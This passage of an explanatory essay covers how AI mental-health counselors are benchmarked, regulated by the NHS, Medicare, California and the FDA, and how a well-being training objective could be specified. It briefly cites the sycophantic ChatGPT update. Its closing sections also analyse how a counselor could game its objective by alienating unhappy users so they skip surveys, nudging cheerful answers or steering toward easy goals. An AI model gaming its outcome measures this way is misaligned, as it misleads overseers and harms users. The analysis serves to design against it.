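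Unlike the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores single answers, *MindEval* scores whole conversations. One language model plays a patient with a detailed life story, the model under test plays the clinician, and a judge model rates the conversation from 1 to 6 on five aspects of good practice. All 12 models averaged below 4. They did worst at avoiding faults typical of AI, such as wordy or unnatural replies, and had more trouble with severely distressed patients. *New benchmark shows top LLMs struggle in real mental health care*, a forum post by RicardoRei, one of the benchmark's creators, reports that scores also fell when conversations ran to 40 turns rather than 20. A model that gives Nadia a good first answer may therefore do worse as the evening goes on. No human therapists took the same test, so it is harder to know how bad a score below 4 is. When psychologists compared two models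 that had talked to the same patient, any two psychologists agreed on the better one 53–76% of the time, depending on the pair, while guessing would give about 50%. The judge model agreed with individual psychologists 56–77% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other, which is a rather loose standard.

*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) pays more attention to whether the scores are reliable. A language model plays users in distress, and a judge from a different developer scores the conversation on 19 metrics, including sycophancy, encouragement of dependence and fit with the user's culture. When Chacón Sartori had the judge answer strict pass-or-fail questions, the results showed that its general ratings had been too generous on 10 of the 19 metrics. The three models tested had overall scores within 0.74 points of one another on a 10-point scale, but differed by up to six points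 on individual metrics. Even the most consistent model scored anywhere from 2 to 10 on one crisis metric when Chacón Sartori ran the same test five times. Scores on the Flourishing AI Benchmark may also vary between runs, since Hilliard and colleagues tested each model only once. Chacón Sartori did not check the EMPATH judge's scores against clinicians' ratings.

### When a developer writes the test

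OpenAI has a conflict of interest with MentalHealthBench because it sells models that the benchmark scores. Even without intending to, its staff may reward the kind of reply they already train their models to give. The company's 2025 crisis tests had a similar weakness, because it used the same guides to train GPT-5 and to grade it.

Other companies with commercial interests are writing these tests. MindEval comes from Sword Health (2025), a digital health company, and Chacón Sartori works for the company MindSurf. Kivira Health paid for the software behind *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk conversations, and some of its staff helped write it. K-Bench discloses this, which helps readers know where to look for bias but does not remove it.

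Open data goes further, because outsiders can redo the grading. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), for example, reuses HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. The researchers used a language model to pick out the conversations about mental health. Clinicians then reviewed the selection, unaware that it included planted conversations they should reject. The researchers used the remaining 610 to test 20 models, with judges from three developers.

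The three judges ranked the models almost identically. Any two rankings correlated at 0.92 or higher, so any two judges put at least 96% of pairs of models in the same order. The choice of judge therefore probably did not favor one developer's models. But all three judges graded against the rubrics in OpenAI's benchmark, so their agreement cannot show that the rubrics reward the right things.

Transluce released even more from its crisis evaluation, including the transcripts, more than a million judging results and a template of its agreements with the developers. Anyone who thinks a behavior deserves more weight can recalculate the results. But developers could train on the released material, as they could with VERA-MH. MindEval reduces this risk by generating new conversations for every model, although the 50 patient profiles stay the same.

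### Good replies and better lives

Even a perfectly fair judge could grade only the text of a reply. Reply B may deserve its 73%, but whether Nadia gets a free weekend depends on whether she calls her brother and what he says. The same reply could lead to a new arrangement in one family and a bitter argument in another. When the user is simulated, nobody can follow up a month later to find out what happened.

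The weights in a rubric are also expert judgments, not measured effects on users. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine* of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The reviewers listed 22 types of harm but found that it remains unclear how often false information, bias and sycophancy occur and how they affect users. Some experiments, such as the three-week trial of sycophancy by Ibrahim and colleagues, have begun to fill this gap. But a clinician who subtracts eight points for taking Nadia's side has no measurement of how much harm that sentence does.

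Researchers could use completed trials to test whether higher scores go with better outcomes. The Therabot and Kai teams measured how users changed, and they could score the stored conversations on an existing rubric to see whether users who got better replies improved more. Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret. The models tested in MindEval did worse with severely distressed patients, so low scores could go with poor outcomes simply because those users were more unwell at the start.

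Random assignment would avoid this problem. Researchers could randomly assign participants to two versions of the same chatbot, only one of which is instructed to ask people with a practical problem who else could help. A month later, the researchers could ask all participants whether they had sought help from another person and how they were doing. If the groups did not differ, it would be hard to justify the seven points in Nadia's rubric for asking who else could help.

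## What payers and laws count: NHS Talking Therapies, California and the FDA

Health services and lawmakers also choose what to measure, and their choices affect who gets paid and who breaks the law. England's public therapy service and a new US Medicare program both judge providers mainly by changes in PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores. A California law requires companies to count crisis referrals. The FDA has not yet decided what evidence a therapy chatbot needs, although its advisers discussed the question in November 2025.

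### How NHS Talking Therapies defines recovery

NHS Talking Therapies offers free treatment for anxiety and depression. Patients fill in the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire, usually the GAD-7, at every session. The service counts a patient as a clinical case if she scores at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or at least 8 on the GAD-7. It counts her as recovered if she started as a case and scores below both cutoffs at the end. For years, the main national target was for half of the patients who started as cases to recover.

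A patient whose PHQ-9 score falls from 10 to 9 can therefore count as recovered, though their depression may not have changed. A patient whose score falls from 24 to 14 does not count as recovered, despite moving from severe to moderate depression.

In 2024 the NHS switched its targets to two other measures. Reliable improvement means a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7, with no equally large rise on the other questionnaire. Reliable recovery means both recovery and reliable improvement. This is how the rules treat four patients whose anxiety stays low throughout:

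| PHQ-9, start → end | Recovery | Reliable improvement | Reliable recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 9 | Yes | No | No |
| 15 → 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 24 → 14 | No | Yes | No |
| 9 → 2 | Not eligible | Yes | Not eligible |

According to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance March 2026* (2026), 57,590 referrals finished a course of treatment that month, and 55,142 of them had started as clinical cases. Of those, 28,245 (51.2%) recovered and 26,713 (48.4%) reliably recovered. So 1,532 patients crossed the cutoff without improving reliably, like the one who went from 10 to 9.

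The opposite problem, reliable improvement without recovery, is more common. In the same month, 39,559 patients reliably improved, 12,846 more than reliably recovered. At most 2,448 of the extra patients had started below the cutoffs, so at least 10,398 improved reliably but were still clinical cases at the end. The move to reliable recovery didn't fix this problem, which affects almost seven times as many people as the one it solved. The separate target for reliable improvement gives services credit for these patients.

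The March statistics give targets of 68% for reliable improvement and 50% for reliable recovery. NHS Providers, which represents NHS organizations, gives the 2026/27 targets as 69% and 51%. NHS England reported rates of 68.5% and 48.1% for June 2026, both below the new targets.

### How the choice of patients affects the results

Even a reliable recovery target favors services that treat people who start closer to the cutoff. Suppose that at two equally good services, patients' PHQ-9 scores fall by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6, whatever the starting score. To recover reliably, patients who start at 12 need a fall of 6 points, which about 63% achieve, while those who start at 22 need a fall of 13, which about 20% achieve.

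| | Patients who start at 12 | Patients who start at 22 | Reliable improvement | Reliable recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 70% | 30% | 63% | 50% |
| Service B | 30% | 70% | 63% | 33% |

Service A meets a 50% target and Service B misses it badly, even though any given patient would benefit equally from therapy at either. A manager at Service B could close the gap by sending severely depressed people elsewhere. Reliable improvement removes this particular incentive because it depends only on how far a score falls.

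The official rates also leave out many of the people who were referred. In June 2026, 160,175 referrals ended, but only 58,029 (36%) ended after a finished course, which requires at least two treatment sessions. A person who leaves disappointed after one session therefore does not lower the recovery rate. Still, it would be unfair to count everyone who did not finish a course as a failure, because many never began treatment or needed a different service.

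The choice of when to end treatment can also improve the figures. The service compares a patient's first and last scores, so a therapist who ends treatment the week a score dips to 9 gets a better result than one who continues through the next bad week. Readers can't tell from the published rates how often therapists do this or turn away harder cases. The distribution of final scores would be more informative. If far more patients finished at 8 or 9 than at 10 or 11, the cutoff would probably be influencing when treatment ends or how people answer.

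### The case for measuring every patient

Supporters of the program, including its co-founder, psychologist David Clark, argue that routine measurement has improved care. Patients answer the questionnaires at every session, so the service has a recent score even for those who stop coming without warning.

Publishing the results also makes poor care harder to hide. NHS England releases recovery rates for local areas and breaks down national results by age and ethnic group, so a health official can ask why one area does worse than its neighbor. Few therapy services disclose this much, and no AI company publishes comparable figures for all its users.

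Recovery rates were well below half in the program's early years and reached about half by 2017, which fits the claim that measurement helps. But there was no comparison group, and changes in who came for treatment could also have raised the rate. Progress has recently stalled. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026) gives a recovery rate of 50.1% across 674,683 completed courses, down from 50.5% a year earlier. The NHS now wants 805,000 courses a year, about 19% more, and higher success rates. Treating more people with milder problems would be the easiest way to achieve both.

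The targets also cover only part of what the service records about its patients. Patients fill in the WSAS, a questionnaire about work, home life and relationships, but no national target uses it. In 2025-26, 64,374 of the referrals that finished treatment had received employment support, 31% more than the year before. Finding a job with that help is important even if a patient's PHQ-9 score stays at 11.

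### Medicare's ACCESS model

Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people and some people with disabilities, has begun to pay directly for changes in these scores. Its ten-year ACCESS experiment started on July 5, 2026, and covers several chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. Organizations that join can use apps and other technology, but they must enroll as Medicare providers and have a physician oversee care.

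CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, caps payment for depression or anxiety at $180 per patient in the first year and $90 in a follow-on year, according to its *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*. Of the $180, Medicare pays $144 and the patient owes $36, which providers may waive. CMS pays half of the $144 in monthly installments and withholds the other $72 until the year ends. A provider earns the full $72 only if at least half its patients meet every required target. CMS can also reduce the payment if too many patients start similar care elsewhere.

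| Measure | Requirement | Effect on payment |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Fall by at least 5 points, or stay below 10 if the patient started there | Patient must meet the target |
| GAD-7 | Fall by at least 4 points, or stay below 10 if the patient started there | Patient must meet the target |
| One question on how much the patient feels she has changed | Submit the answer at the end | Provider must submit it, but any answer will do |
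| WHODAS 2.0 (daily functioning) | Optional | None |

Under these rules, a fall from 24 to 14 counts as a success and a fall from 10 to 9 does not, which reverses the English anomaly. CMS says it sets the minimum relative to each patient's starting point so that providers have less reason to avoid the sickest. Patients who drop out count as failures, so a provider can't improve its results by losing touch with people who are doing badly.

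But ACCESS has anomalies too. Suppose a woman's GAD-7 anxiety score falls from 14 to 10 while her PHQ-9 depression score rises from 4 to 9. She counts as a success because her PHQ-9 score is still below 10, even though it rose by more than her GAD-7 score fell.

Providers can also choose to report the final score at any time from about six months after enrollment to two months after the year ends. If a patient gets worse after an early report, the success still stands, so a chance dip in the score could count as a success. Wang and colleagues estimated a typical error of 2.06 points. With that error, a patient whose depression hasn't changed would show a fall of at least 5 points about 4% of the time. If the provider gave the questionnaire four times and reported only the lowest score, the chance would rise to about 13%. CMS collects scores every quarter and could use them to spot this practice,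 but the quarterly scores do not affect payment.

Providers also earn nothing extra for further improvement once half their patients have met their targets. CMS plans to publish each provider's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were, which could give providers a reason to keep improving them. CMS may also randomly assign a small share of applicants to a control group to test whether the program does better than ordinary care.

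CMS wants to add a target for daily functioning and will use scores from the WHODAS questionnaire to design it. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* lists submitting the questionnaire among the payment measures, but the detailed rules for July 2026 through December 2027 make it voluntary. In these first 18 months, a provider therefore loses no money if its patients feel less depressed but still can't work or see friends.

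Some providers may not join. A critic in *'The economics just don't work'*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, was disappointed by the payment rates. Providers also give up standard Medicare billing for the patients they enroll. $15 a month pays for very little of a clinician's time, which favors organizations that leave most of the work to software.

### Counting crisis referrals in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. A California Legislature analysis contrasts companion chatbots such as Replika with general-use models such as ChatGPT. But the definition depends on what a system can do, so it could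 arguably cover a general-purpose assistant that remembers users and talks with them about their lives.

The law requires a company to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The company must also have a protocol to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and publish the details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

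From July 1, 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The report may contain nothing else, and California's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data online.

Nobody can turn a company's count into a rate without knowing how many users it has. Comparing counts could mislead even if two companies were the same size. Suppose each has a million users, 1,500 of them at risk of suicide. Company X uses the detector from the earlier example, which finds 90% of people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Company Y's detector finds 60% of people at risk but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

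| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk users it refers | 1,350 | 900 |
| At-risk users it misses | 150 | 600 |
| Other users it refers | 9,985 | 999 |
| Count in the public report (one referral each) | 11,335 | 1,899 |

Both companies serve equally troubled people, but Company Y misses four times as many of those at risk. A reader who sees only the last row might wrongly think that Company X's chatbot attracts or creates far more suicidal users. Real counts would be even harder to interpret, because one person can trigger many referrals.

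The count can help identify problems. If a large company reported a count near zero, its detection would probably be broken. A sudden jump at one company would also need explaining, since it could come from a new detector, a surge in users or a change that made its chatbot more harmful. But the count doesn't measure whether anyone called the hotline or whether the call helped.

According to another California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. A high second count could have indicated a fault in the product, though a chatbot may be right to ask a hopeless user about suicide. That version also required regular independent audits. Companies would have had to publish summaries of the findings, according to a California State Assembly analysis.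 The final law dropped both counts and the audits. It still requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but they don't have to report what they measure.

Publishing the count may lead companies to change it in ways that don't make users safer, an example of Goodhart's law. A company that fears bad headlines could make its detector less sensitive, and one that wants to look responsible could add a hotline number to every sad conversation.

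### California's new rules for children

In September 2026 California passed a second law, SB 1119, also known as Adam's Law. It leaves the referral count in place but replaces the earlier law's protections for minors with much stricter ones. Most take effect in July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that lets children use its companion chatbot must by default:

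- limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day
- turn off push notifications
- restrict the chatbot's memory of past conversations

Companies must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from flattering children excessively, encouraging them to rely on it emotionally or discouraging them from taking breaks. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent who has a linked account or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Before releasing or substantially changing a chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and describe how it tested for them. Companies must undergo independent audits by 2029, but those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

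These rules treat engagement as something to limit, and they address much of what went wrong with ChatGPT's April 2025 update. They also cover harms that a referral count doesn't measure. But they only require companies to prevent harm, so a chatbot could comply and still do nothing for a lonely teenager.

### Bans, warnings and privacy rules in other states

Adam Moen, who publishes for the wellness app Veisund, compared the state laws in force or passed by October 2026. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, found six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots:

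| State | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Illinois, Rhode Island, Vermont | Nobody may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it |
| Nevada | Companies may not present an AI as a therapist or offer one "specifically programmed" to provide professional mental health care |
| Tennessee | Nobody may advertise an AI as a qualified mental health professional |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots are legal, but must disclose that they are AI and may not sell users' health information |

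The maximum penalty ranges from $2,500 per violation in Utah to $15,000 in Nevada. Utah gives companies a legal defense if they file a safety policy with the state. Another twelve laws in eleven states, including California and New York, cover companion chatbots. Like SB 243, these laws require a protocol for referring suicidal users to help and a notice that the user is talking to an AI.

These laws mainly regulate who provides therapy, what companies say about their products, how they use data and what happens in a crisis. A company can follow them without knowing whether its users get better. Some rules also depend on how a company describes or designs its product. Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" fits a purpose-built chatbot much better than a general-purpose assistant, even if people bring the same problems to both. A strict law could therefore push people from a chatbot tested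 in clinical trials to one not designed for therapy.

### What the FDA's advisers asked for

The FDA can demand evidence that a treatment works before a company sells it. On November 6, 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed an imaginary product: a prescription chatbot that treats major depression in adults who aren't in therapy. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records the main advice:

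| Stage | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|
| Choice of outcomes | Measures that fit the condition and the patients, including patients' own reports, with new measures alongside existing ones |
| Trial design | Patients like those who will really use it, and a better comparison than a waitlist |
| Safety in trials | Counts of adverse events and of cases the device misses |
| After release | The same kinds of evidence as before, followed over time, including engagement, adherence and symptoms |
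| Labeling | A clear statement that it is not a human therapist, plus crisis information and warnings about overuse |

The committee did not treat engagement as a benefit in itself. It said the links between use, sticking with treatment, symptoms and results may not be well understood, and it wanted developers to study them. It also raised the possibility of limiting screen time and warned that users might form unhealthy attachments to a chatbot. It did not name any measure of well-being or relationships for companies to use.

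FDA staff then asked about riskier versions, including one that would diagnose people by itself and be available without a prescription. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) reports that some committee members seemed shocked by the agency's questions. The committee was more comfortable with chatbots treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. It wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators, and suggested that an autonomous chatbot might have to do as well as one with human involvement. For children, it wanted large trials and devices designed for each age group.

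Therabot's eight-week, waitlist-controlled trial would probably not meet this standard, and nor would the Kai trial, whose lead researcher works for the company that makes Kai.

Some members of the public asked the FDA to go further. In the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), two speakers from Healthsperien called for evidence on daily functioning as well as symptoms, and for a national registry to follow patients after a product's release. Speakers from MIT wanted companies to let outside researchers test their models, because a chatbot can change after the FDA has reviewed it. But Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, argued that existing rules were enough for low-risk wellness products.

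### No authorized chatbot

As of November 2026, the FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care, according to GAO. Two companies advertise that the agency has designated their products for faster review, which does not guarantee approval. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, counted 1,614 authorizations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September, none of them for generative AI that treats a mental health condition. He also found no public follow-up to the committee's meeting. The agency has listed guidance on evidence for digital mental health treatments as under construction, with no publication date.

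For now, a company can avoid FDA review by making more modest claims. Moen explains that the agency's policy on general wellness products covers claims about managing stress but not claims to treat an anxiety disorder. A company may therefore need to prove to the FDA that its product lowers anxiety in diagnosed patients, but may not need to prove that it makes people calmer or improves their lives. Claims about well-being can face less scrutiny than claims about symptoms, even though the evidence that chatbots improve well-being is no stronger.

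The ACCESS program offers another way into the market, because a pilot called TEMPO may allow Medicare providers in ACCESS to use certain digital devices before the FDA has authorized them. The devices must support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, and patients must consent to sharing data with the FDA. The maker of a therapy chatbot that qualified could therefore offer it to Medicare patients first and use their results to seek authorization. Those results would include PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores for every patient who completed the program, but they would include information on daily functioning only if the provider chose to collect it or the FDA asked for it.

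## How an AI counselor's objective could be specified

A company chooses what to train its AI counselor to achieve, even where payers and lawmakers decide what it must report. Two proposals from 2026 would make users' longer-term well-being part of the training objective. Together they provide most of what a complete objective would need, though neither is complete on its own.

### A well-being mode that users choose

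Anderson and colleagues want AI providers to offer at least one widely available mode that is trained for long-term well-being and that users switch on themselves. Providers would keep using ordinary training for tasks such as coding, where people can judge an answer immediately. The researchers define well-being as how much a conversation improves someone's life over time, even if it is unpleasant at the time, as a hard training session is for an athlete.

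They argue that ordinary training answers three questions without anyone deciding them:

| Question | Ordinary training | Well-being mode |
|---|---|---|
| Over what period? | Whether the user likes the reply now | Regret, clarity and progress toward goals, days or weeks later |
| For whom? | The current user | The user, with limits on harm to other people |
| In what role? | Follow the request unless a safety rule forbids it | The user picks: a concierge does the task, a collaborator thinks it through with her, a coach challenges her |

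The right role for the AI can change during a conversation. Suppose a man has been happily developing a business idea with an AI collaborator and mentions that he hasn't slept for three days. Anderson and colleagues would have the AI slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether he wants a different mode before it suggests anything stronger. They do not specify a time period or a target score.

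### Safeguards for each part of flourishing

Ruan and colleagues have a much larger subject, the success of AI across whole economies. They propose that AI systems maximize

R = αΠ + βF

where Π is profit, engagement or output, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. F is itself a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and "planetary" well-being. The last of these is of little use for judging a conversation about a divorce.

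By itself, this formula lets engagement pay for harm. If both weights are 0.5, a system that raises engagement by 10 points and lowers flourishing by 4 gains 3 points overall. Ruan and colleagues therefore add safeguards. They would normally approve an AI system only if:

- flourishing rises overall, compared with what would have happened otherwise
- no important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance
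- no substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss
- the result holds up under other weights, measures and time periods
- the system does at least as well as feasible alternatives

They imagine a company where AI raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, security and meaning. The company would have to redesign the system before expanding it. By the same rule, lowering users' depression scores on the PHQ-9 would not justify expanding an AI counselor that caused those users to lose their friends.

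These safeguards are for people deciding whether to use a system. They are not part of R, so a model trained on R alone would learn to make the tradeoffs the safeguards are meant to prevent. Ruan and colleagues say that the framework is not ready to serve as an AI's reward function, and that nobody has calibrated its weights or tested it in a field trial.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

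OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026, organized around five values, two of which bear closely on users' well-being. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), "human agency" means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. "Care" includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following professional norms.

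Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a tension that counselors face. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need it, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. If a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can say so and help him reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what he will eventually decide as a decision he has already made.

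The previous version, OpenAI (2025), was more explicit about what the model should assume about users. Without evidence to the contrary, the model was to presume that they had a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, truth and the flourishing of humanity. It could politely push back on a request that went against a user's interests, but it had to respect the user's final decision. It could advise someone about a quarrel with a colleague, but never message the colleague on its own initiative.

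Anthropic's corresponding document for Claude is called a constitution, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. An outsider can check an AI counselor's transcripts against rules, for example to see whether the model mentioned a likely regret and then left the choice to the user. Good character is harder to check, but it might carry over to situations that no rule anticipated. Mowshowitz also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they do little to teach a model how to handle hard cases.

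Rules and character both concern how the model behaves, so a model could follow every rule while its users were no better off three months later. Companies also struggle to make models follow their written principles. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 as an example, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its principles.

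### Writing the objective as a formula

A specification for an AI counselor can take the time period and the user's choice from Anderson and colleagues, and the safeguards from Ruan and colleagues. It could be built in four steps:

1. Choose what to improve: the user's well-being and her progress on goals she has set herself.
2. Choose when to measure it, which is called the horizon.
3. Compare the result with how she would have done without the counselor.
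4. Set limits on the harms that no gain may offset.

Written out, the developer would

maximize J(π) = average over users of [ w × ΔW + (1 − w) × ΔG ], measured at time T

subject to K ≤ k, S ≤ s, D ≤ d and H ≤ h

| Symbol | Meaning | Possible value |
|---|---|---|
| π | The counselor's way of replying, which training adjusts | One version of the model |
| J | The average gain that training tries to raise | |
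| T | The horizon | Three months after first use |
| ΔW | Gain in well-being compared with having no counselor, on a scale of 0 to 100 | WHO-5 plus questions on purpose and relationships |
| ΔG | Gain in progress on the user's own goals, also 0 to 100 and compared with no counselor | Up to three goals |
| w | How much well-being counts relative to goals, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| K, k | Users in acute danger whom the counselor fails to guide toward help, and the limit | 150 per million users |
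| S, s | Extra share of users whose symptoms get reliably worse, compared with no counselor, and the limit | 0 |
| D, d | Share of users who become dependent on the counselor, and the limit | 2% |
| H, h | Average weekly hours of human contact lost, compared with no counselor, and the limit | 0 |

If users gain 4 points in well-being and 10 in progress on their goals, the objective J is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. But if they also spend one hour less per week with other people, the counselor fails regardless of J.

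Well-being and goals can still offset each other in this formula, which seems acceptable because a user may reasonably put up with a few stressful months to finish a degree.

The limits need careful definitions. OpenAI's benchmark for emotional reliance scores a model's replies, so a limit on dependence would also need answers from users. Hours of contact can mislead too. Ruan and colleagues point out that a person's loneliness score can stay the same while she has fewer people to call when she is ill, so the developer should also ask users how many people they could call. Because H is an average, one man could stop seeing his drinking friends without this being counted as a failure.

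Averages can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose the counselor worsens symptoms in 4% of adults and 14% of teenagers, and one user in ten is a teenager. The overall figure is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%, which is close to the figure for adults. The limits should therefore apply to each important group separately.

### Why missed crises need a limit and not a price

A developer could avoid constraints by subtracting a penalty for each harm from the average gain, but small gains for many people can then outweigh a disaster for a few.

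Suppose an AI counselor has a million users, of whom 1,500 are in acute danger. Version A asks direct questions about suicide and misses 150 of them. Version B asks fewer uncomfortable questions, and its users gain half a point more on average, but it misses 170 of the people in danger. The developer's weighted sum subtracts 10,000 points for each missed crisis.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
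| Average gain per user | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Total gain | 4,000,000 | 4,500,000 |
| Missed crises | 150 | 170 |
| Penalty | 1,500,000 | 1,700,000 |
| Weighted sum | 2,500,000 | 2,800,000 |
| Within a limit of 150? | Yes | No |

The weighted sum favors Version B, even though 20 more people in danger go without help in exchange for a half-point gain in the average WHO-5 score. One step on one WHO-5 question is worth 4 points, so the average would rise by half a point if one user in eight moved up a single step.

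Raising the penalty above 25,000 points would reverse the result. But if another version missed the same 170 people and gained 2 extra points per user, the penalty would have to exceed 100,000. A large enough gain can outweigh any fixed penalty. With an enormous penalty, however, the counselor might question everyone about suicide every day to catch one more case. A constraint rules out Version B whatever its other benefits, and it adds no reward for such questioning once a version is within the limit.

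The strongest argument for the weighted sum is that some of these trade-offs may be right. The experts Cooper and colleagues interviewed disagreed about a hypothetical therapy bot that cures a severe, otherwise untreatable illness but puts a few users' lives at risk. Some considered the bot responsible, as regulators sometimes judge breakthrough drugs to be, while others had serious reservations.

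A well-chosen limit avoids part of this conflict. Suppose a better counselor relieves depression so well that only 1,000 users are in danger, and it misses 120 of them. It misses a larger share than Version A (12% versus 10%), but fewer people go without help. A limit on missed users per million would allow this counselor, while a limit of 10% of users in danger would rule it out. Where a conflict remains, people should settle it openly when they set the limit. With a weighted sum, training would settle it again with every adjustment, and nobody would notice.

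In practice, a training program can enforce a limit with a price that changes. After each round it calculates

new price = old price + step × (K − k)

and never lets the price fall below zero. With an old price of 10,000, a step of 100 and 170 missed crises against a limit of 150, the new price is 12,000. It keeps rising for as long as the counselor is over the limit, so no gain can outbid it for good. Training may still end before the model is within the limit, so the developer has to check the final version before releasing it.

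### Feedback that arrives months later

A developer using this formula would have to wait three months for a user's answer, rather than seconds for a thumbs-up. Suppose the developer changes how its counselor handles repeated requests for reassurance, and this raises WHO-5 scores by half a point. If scores have a standard deviation of 15, as the Kai results suggest, the effect is d = 0.033. By the trial-size formula used earlier, the developer would need about 14,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

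ChatGPT has enough users for many such tests, but a company the size of Clare's, with a few hundred active users, could not run one. Each test would also take at least three months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

Developers will therefore need earlier signals. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds, using the example of a woman who keeps asking an AI to interpret a romantic interest's ambiguous behavior. Telling her once that he is probably just busy is harmless, but repeating it for weeks can keep her from looking honestly at the situation.

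| Signal | In this example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features of a single reply | A judge scores whether the reply helps her tolerate uncertainty and keeps sympathy separate from agreement | Researchers must first show that these features lead to better lives |
| Predicted outcome | A second model estimates, partway through, how things will turn out for her | The prediction may be wrong |
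| Comparison of whole conversations | Training favors conversations that leave people with less regret | Someone has to collect the outcomes over time |

They list these from cheapest to most expensive. For the predicted outcome, they suggest potential-based shaping, which rewards each step by how much it changes the prediction. Suppose the second model first predicts that a user's well-being will be 52 in three months. After each of the counselor's next three replies, the prediction changes to 55, then 50, then 57. Her actual score on the questionnaire is 54.

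| Event | Prediction or score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 52 | |
| Reply 1 | 55 | +3 |
| Reply 2 | 50 | −5 |
| Reply 3 | 57 | +7 |
| Real answer | 54 | −3 |
| Total | | +2 |

The total is always the real score minus the first prediction, so the counselor gains nothing by upsetting her and then cheering her up. If a flattering third reply made the second model's prediction too high, the counselor loses the excess when her real answer arrives. Anderson and colleagues note that this method helps work out which replies deserve credit but does not determine what the goal should be. If she never answers, the last correction is missing and the counselor keeps a reward of 5.

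### When unhappy users do not answer

Suppose a counselor has 1,000 users. Well-being rises by 10 points for 600 of them and falls by 5 for the other 400, so the true average gain is 4 points. Half of those who improved answer the survey, but only a fifth of those who got worse do.

| | Answers from improved users | Answers from worse-off users | Average in the survey | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
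| Original version | 300 | 80 | +6.8 | +4 |
| Version that loses touch with unhappy users | 300 | 20 | +9.1 | +4 |

The second version helps no one more than the first does, but it annoys the unhappy users enough that only 20 of them answer the survey, so training on the responses would favor it.

Medicare's ACCESS program counts dropouts as failures, which removes this incentive. But that rule would also penalize an AI counselor whose users recover and stop using it, and could reward the counselor for pestering people to fill in forms.

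The company could do better by phoning a random sample of those who did not answer. Of 62 people chosen at random from the 620 missing in the original version, about 30 will have improved and 32 will have got worse, for an average gain of 2.3. Combining 380 answers at 6.8 with 620 people at 2.3 gives 4, the true average. Some people won't pick up the phone, so in practice the correction would be less exact. But the company would need only 62 calls, and it could offer to pay people for their time.

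### Raising the answers without improving lives

Even if everyone answered, a counselor could raise scores by teaching users to describe their lives more cheerfully or steering them toward easy goals.

The specification can make it harder for the counselor to influence users' answers by separating it from the measurement. Another organization could send the questionnaire on a random day, without showing the counselor the date or the answers. Users could record their goals before the first conversation and change them later, but they would rate their progress on both the old goals and the new ones. The developer could also keep some measures out of training. If the score used in training rose by 6 points and a similar questionnaire kept out of training rose by only 1, the counselor would probably have learned to influence the answers.

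### Different targets for different users

One formula need not treat all users alike. Someone who can barely get out of bed probably needs relief from depression first, while Omar, who has almost no symptoms but is rarely cheerful, has little to gain from it. A sudden switch at a PHQ-9 score of 10 would treat people who score 9 and 10 very differently. A gradual weight on symptom relief avoids this:

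v = (PHQ-9 score at the start − 5) / 15, kept between 0 and 1

Symptom relief, rescaled to 0 to 100, counts for v of the user's target, and well-being and goals share the rest.

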